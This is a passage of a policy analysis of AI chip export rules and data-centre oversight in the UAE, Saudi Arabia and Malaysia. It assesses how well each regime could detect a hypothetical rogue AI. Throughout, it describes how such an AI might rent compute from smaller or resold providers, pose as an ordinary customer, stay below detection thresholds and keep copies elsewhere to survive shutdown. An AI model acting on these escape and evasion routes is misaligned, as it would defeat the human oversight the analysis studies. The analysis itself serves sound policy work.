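The rule removed the UAE from Country Groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons concerns) and D:4 (missile concerns) and added it to A:5, the most favored group. This alone would have ended the chip license requirement for ordinary Emirati buyers, because BIS was then enforcing that requirement only for certain D groups and for companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. BIS therefore added an exception that kept the license requirement for AI chips bound for the UAE unless the ultimate consignee, who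 takes final delivery, and every end user were on an approved-entity list.

The requirement also covers transfers inside the country. If G42 imports chips without a license, it can't then transfer them to an unlisted company in Dubai. Purchasers and intermediaries don't need to be on the list, so a trading company can arrange a sale as long as it doesn't keep the chips.

The approved-entity list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the export rules, has three kinds of recipient. Some of them can also use Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), an exception that allows shipments of many other sensitive goods, including some military items, without individual licenses.

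| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a license? | Other goods under STA? | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, X.AI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| All others | No | No | Not applicable |

The approval for government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations, contractors or grantees. MGX, an Emirati AI investor, is not on the list, though BIS said it intended to review license applications involving MGX favorably.

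Other companies can ask to join. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. For STA, BIS said it would consider the applicant's compliance record and capabilities. It did not publish a security standard that would guarantee a place, although it had done so for validated end users.

Some Emirati companies outside the list already offer access to advanced chips. CairoScene's *Innovation City Launches UAE's First Sovereign AI Data Centre* (2026), published days before the rule took effect, describes a facility where AI companies can use Nvidia B200s. Innovation City is not an approved recipient, so it would need a license to receive more of them. An AI looking to rent compute may find a smaller provider like this one easier to approach than a campus reserved for hyperscalers. But BIS can still ask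 such a provider about its customers before licensing more chips.

### What counts as an end user

Who must be on the approved-entity list depends largely on the meaning of "end user", which export rules define as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses an item. On an ordinary reading, this excludes remote customers, so they don't have to be on the list. The list therefore controls who can hold AI chips in the UAE but does little to control who rents them.

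BIS warned that being on the list does not override Part 744 of its rules, which restricts exports for dangerous uses and to forbidden users. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), companies also remain liable for knowingly helping with a violation or evading the rules. "Knowing" includes being aware of a high probability of a violation, so a supplier can't ignore clear warning signs of diversion. These provisions give companies a reason to be careful, but they don't require G42 to report its customers.

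### The April 2027 deadline

BIS wrote in its introduction to the rule that if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, they will have to apply to keep their approval. The list itself is stricter, because the approval expires automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Changing ownership may persuade BIS to give that notice, but it would not obviously extend the approval by itself.

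The Federal Register puts the expiry at April 6, 2027 in both places where it gives the date, but two summaries of the rule differ. Morgan Lewis describes the expiry as 270 days after April 6, although April 6 is itself 270 days after the rule took effect. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, a summary from the law firm Skadden by Egan, Leiter and colleagues, gives April 10.

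BIS did not define what it means to become a US company. According to TNW, Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. The executives were also considering setting up a new company in the United States. They had made no final decision, and G42 declined to comment on possible transactions.

The two options might affect oversight very differently. An American majority owner could appoint directors and demand records, but a new American company might satisfy a legal test while Sheikh Tahnoun and his staff kept running the same data centers in Abu Dhabi.

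### Did Washington give up oversight?

Just Security argued that the rule was a surrender. It said that G42 and the Emirati government now had "near-unfettered access" to the best American AI technology, and that G42 could buy millions of chips without the security conditions on earlier shipments. It also argued that the change would reduce the US government's visibility and legal authority in the Gulf, and that Washington had received little in return.

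Lawyers who advise exporters drew attention to the controls that remained. In *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, Squire Patton Boggs objected to press coverage that described the goods as license-free, because the rule widens exceptions to the license requirements and recipients need approval by name. Morgan Lewis concluded that BIS had not generally eased exports of advanced chips to the UAE. Egan and colleagues, however, called the change a "meaningful liberalization" with some limitations. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argued that the decision would strengthen AI security, according to Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*.

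The lawyers are right that the general license requirement is still in place. An unlisted company in Dubai is in a much weaker position than one in France, which is also in A:5 but has no such list. Just Security's comparison with NATO allies is therefore too simple. Saying that buyers were approved by name isn't quite accurate either, because BIS approved Emirati government agencies as a group and did not list the American companies' subsidiaries individually.

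The rule is less strict than the number of approved companies suggests. The approved buyers include the company building the 5-gigawatt campus and eight American companies. Among the eight are the largest cloud providers, for which the two governments reserved much of the campus's capacity. Most of the chips planned for the UAE could therefore arrive without a license. BIS expected the rule to reduce license applications by only about 50 a year across all types of goods, but one license can cover tens of thousands of chips.

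Just Security is also right about security conditions. The rule sets no limit on quantity, no building standard, and no duty to file customer lists or report how the chips are used. It doesn't cancel the conditions on chips that had already arrived under license, so G42 may still have to observe those for its first batch, but new chips arrive without them. G42 promised in July to maintain "rigorous safeguards", and it has a strong commercial reason to do so while its approval is temporary, but it can change voluntary safeguards more easily than license conditions.

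Just Security warned that the rule removed limits on remote access by Chinese customers, because BIS had imposed those limits through licenses that G42 no longer needed. This gap existed in July, but BIS partly closed it with its November rule on remote access.

Washington still has some oversight, because it can take G42 off the list or let its approval expire. But it gave up the routine chance to ask questions and set terms before each large purchase. That is a substantial loss for finding a rogue AI, though it matters less for pressuring G42 once someone has found one.

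The arrangement may end for political reasons. A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoun bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency venture, months before the Commerce Department approved the chips. Democrats raised the purchase at the February hearing. Helberg rejected the suggestion that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, and TNW reports that there has been no finding of improper conduct. According to Just Security, the rule could be vulnerable if Washington's leadership or its relationships in the region change.

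### The Iran war

The war with Iran, which began in late February 2026, made it harder to build and run data centers even as BIS was easing chip imports. In early March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE and landed near a third in Bahrain. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon reported structural damage, power failures, and water damage from firefighting.

More strikes followed. Tom's Hardware reported that Amazon told customers its UAE region could not reliably support their applications and urged them to move elsewhere. Some work kept running normally, and Amazon suspended the related billing. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles again hit Amazon data centers in Bahrain.

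In mid-September, Amazon said it could not restore data stored only in one of its three UAE availability zones, which are separate groups of data centers within a region (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Amazon is replacing the damaged equipment, and as an approved company it can import AI chips for its UAE sites without a license.

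Amazon's customers recovered much better than its buildings did, and most restored their operations in other regions from backups or from data they could still reach. Careem, a Dubai-based company, moved overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*. Rogue AIs with copies in other data centers could likewise survive the loss of one. Disabling a data center, even with missiles, stops only the copies running there, and it harms every other customer in the building.

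Iran has threatened Stargate UAE too. In April its armed forces released a video with a map of the site. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed. Emirati officials have since reconsidered the campus, according to the six people who spoke to Reuters. They expect the first gigawatt to go ahead in Abu Dhabi with more protection from air attack, but the other 4 gigawatts will probably be spread across the country. Officials have considered building some data centers underground and putting the most sensitive ones inside mountains. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review.

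Spreading out the campus would also make it harder to watch, because inspectors would have more places to visit. Just Security judged from satellite images that construction at the main site was continuing, but such images would reveal less about a data center inside a mountain.

The war has also weakened the economic case for building in the UAE. Before it, connecting a 100-megawatt data center there took about 22 months on average, according to a model that Just Security cites, compared with about two years in the United States. Under what it considers fairly conservative assumptions, the war adds:

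- a six-month construction delay;
- 10% to construction costs, excluding computing equipment;
- annual war insurance of 0.5% of capital spending.

With all three, the returns on a data center in the UAE would probably fall below those in the United States. A six-month delay alone would turn the UAE's two-month lead into a four-month lag. On a $30 billion project like Stargate UAE, the insurance would cost $150 million a year. These figures are assumptions, not measurements of what builders are paying, but at least one company, Pure Data Centre Group, has paused planned investments in the region.

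The delays limit how many rogue AIs could run in the UAE in the near future, but a small population would need only a tiny part of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts.

### What Washington can see and stop

In early 2026 the Commerce Department had to approve G42's chips before they left for the UAE. It could demand reports as a condition, and BIS had committed to monitoring compliance. G42 had received at most a first batch by spring, so it had a strong incentive to answer questions to get the rest. The main weakness was secrecy, because nobody outside the arrangement could tell whether the reports covered customers or only hardware.

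By late 2026 BIS no longer had to approve G42's purchases in advance. It can still ask sellers for their export records, and it keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities. Exporters using STA have to file an electronic record of each shipment, but G42 is not approved for STA. Other rules require filings for most high-value cargo leaving the United States, but not for a server that goes straight from a factory in Taiwan to Abu Dhabi.

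Information about how the chips are used has to come from the companies. G42's common operating picture could give US officials a better view than they had at the start of the year, if G42 finishes it and shares the results. Microsoft's audit rights come from its own deal with G42, so the July rule did not remove them. American cloud companies have records of who pays for their servers in the UAE, and US authorities can approach those companies in the United States. Officials probably know least about chips held by Emirati government agencies, which can import them without a license or an end date, though an agency such as a defense ministry is unlikely to rent computing time to outsiders.

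An export decision wouldn't be enough to stop a rogue AI, because BIS can't switch off a chip in Abu Dhabi and couldn't under the old licenses either. If copies of the AI were running on an American company's servers, US officials could ask that company to suspend the account, perhaps without involving the Emirati government. If they were on G42's own cloud, officials would have to persuade G42 or Abu Dhabi. The man who controls G42 is also the UAE's national security adviser. He could probably get the servers shut down quickly if he accepted the evidence, but few people could overrule him if he didn't.

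In such a dispute, Washington could credibly threaten to take a company off the list. BIS issued the July rule without advance notice or public comment, and could probably remove a company just as quickly. Removal now would cut off new chips while most of the campus is still unbuilt. The threat will weaken as G42 accumulates chips, because losing access to new ones would not stop it from using those it already had.

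The April 2027 deadline gives BIS a chance to restore some of what it gave up. If G42 loses its approval, it will need licenses again, and BIS can attach conditions to them. If G42 becomes American-owned, US authorities may gain more direct access to its records. BIS could also extend the approval by notice without requiring anything more.

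## Saudi Arabia: chips still licensed one approval at a time

No other Middle Eastern state has the status that BIS gave the UAE in July 2026, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). Advanced American chips still need a license to enter Saudi Arabia, even when the buyer is an American company, so Washington can ask who will use the chips each time a Saudi buyer wants more.

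### Humain's plans

The main buyer is Humain, a company launched in May 2025 by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. It builds data centers, sells computing power and offers Arabic-language AI models, and it is preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). The state oil company, Aramco, owns 49% of Humain, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, says the Saudi strategy is to rent computing power to emerging markets in Africa and Asia.

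In May 2025 NVIDIA announced that Humain would build up to 500 megawatts of data centers over five years, with several hundred thousand chips. Six months later Humain raised the figure to as many as 600,000 chips in three years. But the new total includes chips for data centers in the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*, and those chips don't need an export license.

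Humain also announced a Saudi data center of at least 500 megawatts with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to *HUMAIN Expands Strategic Partnership with NVIDIA*, a company release, xAI would use it to train and run its Grok models. The first cluster would have about 18,000 GB300s.

Humain has also signed deals with two of Nvidia's American rivals: a $10 billion deal with AMD for 500 megawatts over five years, and a separate deal with Qualcomm for 200 megawatts starting in 2026, according to Fortune (2025). AMD and Humain now aim for up to 1 gigawatt by 2030, according to Fierce Network's *HUMAIN taps AMD, Cisco and Together AI*.

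### What Washington has approved and what has arrived

By November 2025, the Commerce Department had approved only 35,000 Nvidia GB300s or the equivalent for Humain, which is 5.8% of the 600,000 chips in the company's plan. If half of the 600,000 are for Saudi Arabia, the approval covers about 12% of the Saudi share. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, nevertheless wrote that month that the company had received "the full export control approvals" for Nvidia's latest chips, according to Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN*.

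The approved chips would not fill the 500-megawatt xAI site either. At 350 GB300s per megawatt, the site would hold 175,000 chips, and the approval would cover 20% of them. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute uses a higher figure of about 500 chips per megawatt. At that density, the site would hold 250,000, and the approval would cover 14%.

According to Just Security, Humain had received at least some Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the GB300) by December 2025, and some government services were reportedly using them. In August 2026, Techstrong IT reported that the approval had allowed Humain to begin importing its 35,000 chips. Neither outlet said how many had been delivered.

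By the end of August, Humain was also serving customers "in the Kingdom and beyond" with AMD's MI355X chips, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). These chips are also powerful enough to need a license. They may count toward the 35,000 allowance, because the Commerce Department set it in Nvidia equivalents.

Most of the buildings don't exist yet. Humain had planned to open sites in Riyadh and Dammam in the second quarter of 2026, each with up to 100 megawatts, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia’s Humain to launch data centers with US chips* (2025). In September 2026 it had just begun work with DataVolt, another Saudi data center company, on the first 100 megawatts of a 1.5-gigawatt campus, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). The campus is at Oxagon on the Red Sea coast, across the peninsula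 from Iran. A month later Humain was still inviting bids to build a 100-megawatt data center in Riyadh, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

Power may be a tighter limit than licensing. In November 2026 a Saudi state fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million. About $293 million is for chips that need roughly 25 megawatts, and $373 million is for grid connections that could eventually serve 1 gigawatt. Nexithon Technologies interprets this as a bet that the shortage will move from chips to power connections. If it does, faster licensing would not speed up Humain's expansion much.

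### Why Saudi Arabia still needs licenses

Saudi Arabia still needs licenses for AI chips because it remains in Country Group D:4, which the UAE left in July. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) tightened the rules in November but kept the existing license requirements.

Amazon and xAI no longer need licenses in the UAE, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). They still need them for their planned sites in Saudi Arabia.

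The US-Saudi Strategic AI Partnership, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, signed in November 2025, did not remove the licensing requirement. According to Middle East AI News, it covers the supply of chips, data centers, AI applications, national capabilities and investment. Its published outline doesn't include the promise to improve know-your-customer checks that the UAE made in its agreement with the US.

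Just Security predicted that Saudi Arabia, other Gulf states and Israel would ask for the same treatment as the UAE, and doubted that a rule favoring the UAE over them could last. By early December there was no public sign of a formal Saudi request.

*Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang's departure as Nvidia's chief executive in November left Gulf governments worried that Washington might grow more reluctant to approve chips. The departure also gave members of Congress new arguments for adding chip controls to the annual defense bill. Soliman told Hancock that the Gulf deals rest on agreements between governments and would survive. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honor its contracts but focus more on compliance, including checks on who ends up using its chips.

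### What repeated approval gives Washington

The November 2025 approval covers a total of 35,000 chips, which Humain can presumably import in several batches without a new decision from BIS. But it will probably need another approval soon.

In October 2026 Humain announced plans for about 27,000 more Nvidia chips. The first 6,000 are Blackwells and the other 21,000 are from the newer Vera Rubin generation, which Humain hopes to have running by mid-2027, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). With the 18,000 GB300s planned for the first xAI cluster, that makes 45,000 chips, 10,000 more than the approval covers. The gap may be larger, because a Vera Rubin chip is more powerful than a GB300 and could count as more than one. Unless Humain drops part of this plan or already has an unannounced approval, it will need further approval from BIS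 before the newer chips can ship.

BIS could then check whether Humain had filed complete reports on the chips it already had, and could set new conditions for the next ones. This flexibility is useful because the threat is changing quickly. The Commerce Department approved the first chips eight months before the Hugging Face attack, but a license issued in 2027 could require Humain to verify that a real person or company is behind every account. To demand the same of G42, BIS would have to change the approved-entity list or threaten to remove G42 from it.

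It is also easier to withhold a license than to remove a company from a published list, because removal openly confronts the company's government. BIS can leave an application pending without making any public accusation, while Humain's new building stands empty. AI chips become outdated quickly, so Humain will keep wanting new ones even after it has installed many.

This leverage has limits. The license conditions are as secret as G42's were, and may not cover customers at all. Washington may also use its leverage to seek investment, as it reportedly did with the UAE's pledges, and may then have less bargaining power left to demand customer checks.

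Withholding chips also would not directly affect a rogue AI, which could keep running on hardware Humain already had. The threat of withholding them would help only if Humain or the Saudi government wanted the next shipment badly enough to find and shut down the AI's copies.

### Would delay push buyers toward China?

Critics of tight licensing argue that if American chips arrive late or on unclear terms, buyers will go elsewhere. David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, told an investment forum in Riyadh in May 2025 that the United States could manage security risks without blocking the global spread of its chips, Reuters reported.

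Soliman made the argument about China more directly in a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, writing that clear, permanent standards would encourage emerging markets to choose American technology over Chinese alternatives. He also warned that a "regulatory fog" between approval and delivery could reduce the return on chips with a short useful life, and he wanted the Commerce Department to publish its security requirements. People worried about rogue AI would want them published too, even if they preferred slower exports, because outsiders could then see whether Humain has to identify its end users.

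Saudi organizations do business with Chinese AI companies. Aramco has spoken openly about using models from China's DeepSeek, according to Fortune. TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026) reports that Humain commissioned the model from MiniMax, a Chinese developer. The Washington Institute describes a deal between the Saudi telecom company Mobily and BytePlus, owned by TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to build cloud infrastructure.

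But these deals are for models and cloud services, and Saudi companies made several of them while Humain was importing American chips. The deals don't show that a late license caused anyone to switch. When Humain looked for alternatives to Nvidia's chips, it chose AMD, Qualcomm and Groq, all American companies. The evidence so far suggests that Saudi buyers want both American chips and Chinese software, so a moderate delay probably wouldn't drive them to Chinese chips, though a long or indefinite one might.

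If it did, the US would lose oversight as well as sales. A Saudi data center full of Chinese chips would not need BIS approval for its next shipment, and no American supplier would have records of what it had bought.

### Who would use the chips

Humain had already sold out its existing and planned data centers by August 2025, mostly to customers abroad, according to a Semafor column by Medved. Several of the customers it has announced since then are cloud companies that will rent the chips out again, so an unknown tenant might get access through one of them even though Humain itself sells to a few large customers.

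Together AI, an American cloud company, plans a 250-megawatt data center with Humain and intends to sell its capacity worldwide. Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts at Oxagon, where operations should begin in late 2027, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). Amazon first planned to install and manage up to 150,000 AI chips in Riyadh, according to Channel Post MEA's *AWS and HUMAIN Expand Partnership with NVIDIA AI Infrastructure*. The Washington Institute puts Amazon's more recent deal at 50 megawatts, which would hold about 17,500 GB300s.

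The October program with Nvidia adds two more users. According to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), it sets aside 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer and 20 megawatts for Humain's own cloud service.

| Customer | Planned capacity | Who would run work on the chips |
|---|---:|---|
| xAI | 500 MW or more | Mainly xAI |
| Together AI | 250 MW | Its cloud customers |
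| Amazon | 50 MW | Its cloud customers |
| Nebius | Up to 50 MW | Its cloud customers |
| Unnamed American customer | 50 MW | Unknown |
| Humain Cloud | 20 MW | Its cloud customers |

These plans add up to 920 megawatts, of which about 370, or 40%, would go to companies that rent to others. The total is rough because some of the agreements are preliminary and the list leaves out most of the AMD capacity.

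The xAI site would be the hardest for an outside AI to use. If xAI uses all the chips for its own models, a rogue AI would have to break in or be an xAI model that had escaped its developer's control. On the rented capacity, it could pose as an ordinary customer. A model that needs a hundred chips would take up about 0.1% of the Together AI site, and Humain, like G42 in Abu Dhabi, might not know who was renting the chips.

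Humain's choice of customers still makes supervision easier, because a few large cloud companies are easier to oversee than the many small providers in an open rental market like Malaysia's. As in the UAE, US officials can also request customer records directly from the American companies, here Amazon and Together AI. How well these companies check their customers would matter more than anything Humain does, and a rogue AI that could fool Together AI in Saudi Arabia could probably also fool it in the United States.

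Washington has less direct access to customers who rent from a Saudi company. With as many chips per megawatt as the October program, Humain Cloud's 20 megawatts would hold about 6,000 Vera Rubin chips, enough to run at least 60 large models. DataVolt also wants to sell computing power abroad from a $1 billion data center (Martin, 2026, *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM*). US officials would depend on whatever the chip licenses require the two companies to report, or on Saudi cooperation.

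## Malaysia: a large rental market with no duty to name end users

Malaysia doesn't require a license to import AI chips, and until November 2026 the US didn't require an export license for sales to most Malaysian buyers. Data center operators in Malaysia also don't have to tell the government who their end users are. Of the three hubs, Malaysia is closest to the lax host that people worried about in the 2024 forum debate.

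### The boom in Johor

The boom is centered on Johor, the southern state across a narrow strait from Singapore. Johor drew $35 billion in investment after Singapore put a moratorium on new data centers, according to Gulf Times' *Malaysia’s data centre boom faces scrutiny over power, water, community impact* (2026), and Malaysia overtook Singapore as the region's fastest-growing hub. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, attributes part of Southeast Asia's appeal to its professed neutrality, which made it a place where American chips could serve Chinese demand.

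In 2021 Malaysia approved RM1.25 billion of data center investment, 0.4% of all the investment it approved that year. In the first half of 2026 it approved RM95.8 billion (roughly $24 billion), 43.9% of the total. The figures for both periods come from Teoh (2026), *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. By the end of September the total for data centers and cloud computing had reached RM123.5 billion across 86 projects, according to Mustaffa (2026), *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. If the two 2026 figures count the same things, approvals slowed in the third quarter, before Washington tightened its rules.

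Many of the approved data centres haven't been built yet, though. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports that 55 of the 117 approved projects were operating by November 2026. Capacity was about 1.4 gigawatts, an average of 25 megawatts per operating site. The government gives much larger figures for the future, some of which appear in The Star's *12.3GW energy capacity approved for data centres as of August, Parliament told* (2026). The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, gave reporters the largest in November.

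| Measure | Gigawatts |
|---|---:|
| Capacity in November 2026 | 1.4 |
| Projected peak demand in 2030 | 8.39 |
| Electricity supply approved by August 2026 | 12.3 |
| Maximum demand of all 117 projects | 23.5 |

Part of the gap comes from operators reserving power long before they need it. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators may have signed for large amounts of electricity to lock in the price, with half of it set aside for Chinese clients. The profit could outweigh the penalty for leaving the power unused. He thought up to half of the future capacity companies had signed for in Southeast Asia might never materialize. The government now plans to charge operators for power they reserve and don't use, according to The Star's *Data centres must pay for unused power allocations, says Johari* (2026).

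So 1.4 gigawatts is the best figure for what a rogue AI could try to rent today. There is no good public figure for how much of that capacity runs AI chips, and some Malaysian data centers run ordinary cloud services for social media and online shopping. Officials may not know the split either, since the trade ministry is only now planning to ask new applicants how many graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) they will bring in.

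### What 1% of the capacity would hold

One percent of 1.4 gigawatts is 14 megawatts, enough to power about 4,900 GB300-class chips at 350 chips per megawatt. That is roughly 50 times the 96 chips that might keep one large model running.

This is an upper bound because the calculation assumes that every megawatt powers the newest AI chips. Some of the capacity runs ordinary servers, and some probably stands idle. If AI chips took up a quarter of the total, 1% of the AI share would be about 1,200 chips. Many chips are also unavailable to a newcomer because a large customer has already leased them.

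Renting the upper bound of 4,900 chips would cost about $43 million a year at the Paris post's illustrative price of $1 per chip-hour, so the rogue AIs would need the income of a substantial business. But the 96 chips for a single large model would be only about 0.02% of Malaysia's capacity, much too little to show up in national figures.

### Builder, tenant and user

A single hall of servers can involve three companies. One builds the data center and arranges the land and electricity. Another rents space in it and installs the chips, and a third uses the chips over a network, often from another country.

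Tan gives the example of a data center in Johor owned by YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, the Malaysian unit of the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, operated Nvidia chips there on behalf of the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

Companies split the work this way for ordinary commercial reasons. A building lasts for decades, and a local company is well placed to get the permits and the grid connection. AI chips go out of date within a few years, so buying them carries a different risk. Chinese users also have a legal reason, because leasing reportedly gave them access to advanced chips that the United States has not let them import since 2022.

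Under this arrangement, YTL would have to ask its tenant who was using the chips, and outsiders know even less. YTL Power, the listed company that holds the data center business, lost an eighth of its market value in the week after news broke about Megaspeed. One investment analyst told Teoh that the implications would be significant "if" Megaspeed accounted for a meaningful part of YTL's capacity. The analyst apparently didn't know how much of that capacity YTL's best-known tenant used, so a customer of that tenant could easily escape notice.

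A rough industry estimate is that about half of Malaysia's capacity, or around 700 megawatts, serves the Chinese market. Serving Chinese customers was not in itself illegal, but the estimate shows how much of the market has depended on remote users whose identity is politically awkward. Providers that depend on these users have little commercial reason to ask them more questions than required.

Nvidia requires its cloud partners, which include YTL, to give it some know-your-customer information and to limit Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer. The cap applies to each partner, so it doesn't contradict the estimate of half for the whole country. It wouldn't stop a rogue AI posing as a business from, say, Australia. The customer information might be more useful, depending on how far down the chain of tenants it reaches. But it goes to Nvidia, which wants to sell more chips, and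 the Malaysian government may never see it.

If new US restrictions drive out Chinese customers, providers could have a lot of empty space, and charges for unused electricity would add to the pressure to fill it. For a while, that could make it easier for an unknown customer with money to rent chips in Johor. But data center companies were still telling bankers in November that demand exceeded supply. If that is right, providers can be selective about their customers.

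### The permit for chips that leave

Malaysia's main control on AI chips applies when they leave the country. In July 2025, after allegations of smuggling, the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced a permit requirement in *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025). The requirement covered any export of these chips and any shipment of them through Malaysia to another country.

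The legal order behind the announcement is narrower. It relies on Section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a "catch-all" provision for goods not on Malaysia's list of strategic items. An exporter must notify the ministry at least 30 days in advance if it knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone will use the chips for a "restricted activity". The Act defines this as supporting weapons of mass destruction or the systems that deliver them, or doing business with people who do.

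Training a chatbot isn't a restricted activity. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) concludes that, on a plain reading, an exporter who doesn't suspect weapons use doesn't have to give notice, though MITI might still insist on it. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* also leaves open how closely MITI would examine exports to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI work. A trader who shipped servers from Johor to Shanghai could be breaking American law and still be able to argue that no Malaysian permit was needed.

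The order covers powerful chips from any country, so in that respect it is broader than the announcement. Its main category copies the American definition of advanced AI chips and excludes chips that both have a TPP below 4,800 and are not designed or marketed for data centers.

Where the order applies, the exporter sends an assessment form to the ministry's Strategic Trade Secretariat, which decides whether the shipment may go ahead and whether it needs a permit. The application must include a re-export license from the country the chips came from and the manufacturer's classification of the product, according to Donovan & Ho's *MITI directive on export, transshipment and transit of advanced artificial intelligence chips*. For American chips, Malaysia therefore relies on BIS to approve the re-export first.

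An individual who knowingly breaks the notification rule faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to RM10 million, or both. A company faces a fine of up to RM20 million (about $5 million), or up to half that if it broke the rule unknowingly.

MITI described the order as a way to close a gap while it considered adding AI chips to the official list. Exporters need a permit for every listed item, whether or not they suspect it will be used in weapons, so listing the chips would remove most of the doubt about weapons use. A year later Malaysia had not listed them. Its July 2026 notice to the World Trade Organization, WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026), still classes advanced AI chips as "unlisted" strategic goods. The ministry had also proposed 33 amendments to the Act and its regulations, which it hoped would take effect at the start of 2026. One of them concerned how the ministry designates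 strategic items, according to Baker McKenzie's summary of the proposals, *Malaysia*.

It is hard to tell whether anyone has used the permit, because there seem to be no public figures for applications, approvals or refusals. In November 2026, 16 months after the requirement began, MITI said it was checking with Customs whether any chips brought into Malaysia had left again, and if so, whether legally. If exporters had been applying for permits routinely, the ministry should have been able to answer at least part of that from its own files.

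None of this would do much to stop a rogue AI. The permit applies to hardware, and an AI renting chips in Johor has no need to move them because its work crosses the border as data.

### A planned law on chips and power

Johari said on November 12 that Malaysia was considering a law to monitor data centers and their use of high-performance chips. Under the plan, applicants would disclose a data center's operator, its location and the number of GPUs it will bring in, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

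At a press conference the same day, he explained why he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. If a company buys GPUs for its own use in data centers, he said, "I cannot see what law" the government would use. He was talking about diversion, but a rogue AI would present the same difficulty. The company renting it chips would own them legally and use them in an ordinary rental business. Unless the AI had committed an offense such as fraud, Malaysian officials might struggle to find a legal basis for demanding the company's records.

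The proposed law might not fix that. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, operators would report both the AI chips they import and the electricity they use. If a site had imported 10,000 chips but used only enough power for 6,000, the government could ask where the other 4,000 had gone. Tom's Hardware was skeptical because chips' actual power draw varies and the plan lacked physical audits.

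The method would be even weaker against a rogue AI. A smuggled chip leaves a gap in the power readings, but a chip rented by a rogue AI draws power as it would for any other customer. Officials would need account and customer information to find the AI, but the plan Johari described would identify the building's operator, which is usually the easiest party to find.

Malaysia is also preparing a Digital Infrastructure (Data Center) Bill, which should go to the cabinet in 2027, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia unveils circular economy framework, moves to regulate data centers* (2026). The Ministry of Economy presented the bill mainly as a way to manage energy and water use and ensure that the local economy benefits. Malaysians have been arguing about these issues, and the country's first community protests against data centers took place in 2026. It is unclear whether the bill will include the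 monitoring rules. If it does, they probably won't take effect soon.

### The trade agreement with Washington

Malaysia made promises about export controls in its October 2025 trade agreement with the United States. The US Trade Representative's fact sheet, *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, describes them mildly as a commitment to cooperate on export controls and investment security.

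Malaysian critics described a much heavier obligation. They said Article 5.2 would require Malaysia to align with every unilateral US export control and to help stop Malaysians from doing business with companies on the US Entity List. They saw this as the end of the country's traditional non-alignment.

If the critics are right, Malaysia has promised to support whatever chip controls the US adopts, including the license requirement of November 2026. On paper, that would be a stronger commitment than the UAE's promise to cooperate on customer checks. But a promise between governments doesn't by itself set record-keeping rules for a data center company in Johor. Malaysia would have to put it into domestic law first. More than a year after the agreement, Johari still couldn't name a law he could use against a company running its own GPUs.

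Like the American rules, the agreement targets named companies and particular countries, so it would do little about a rogue AI with no ties to either.

### How Malaysia responded in November 2026

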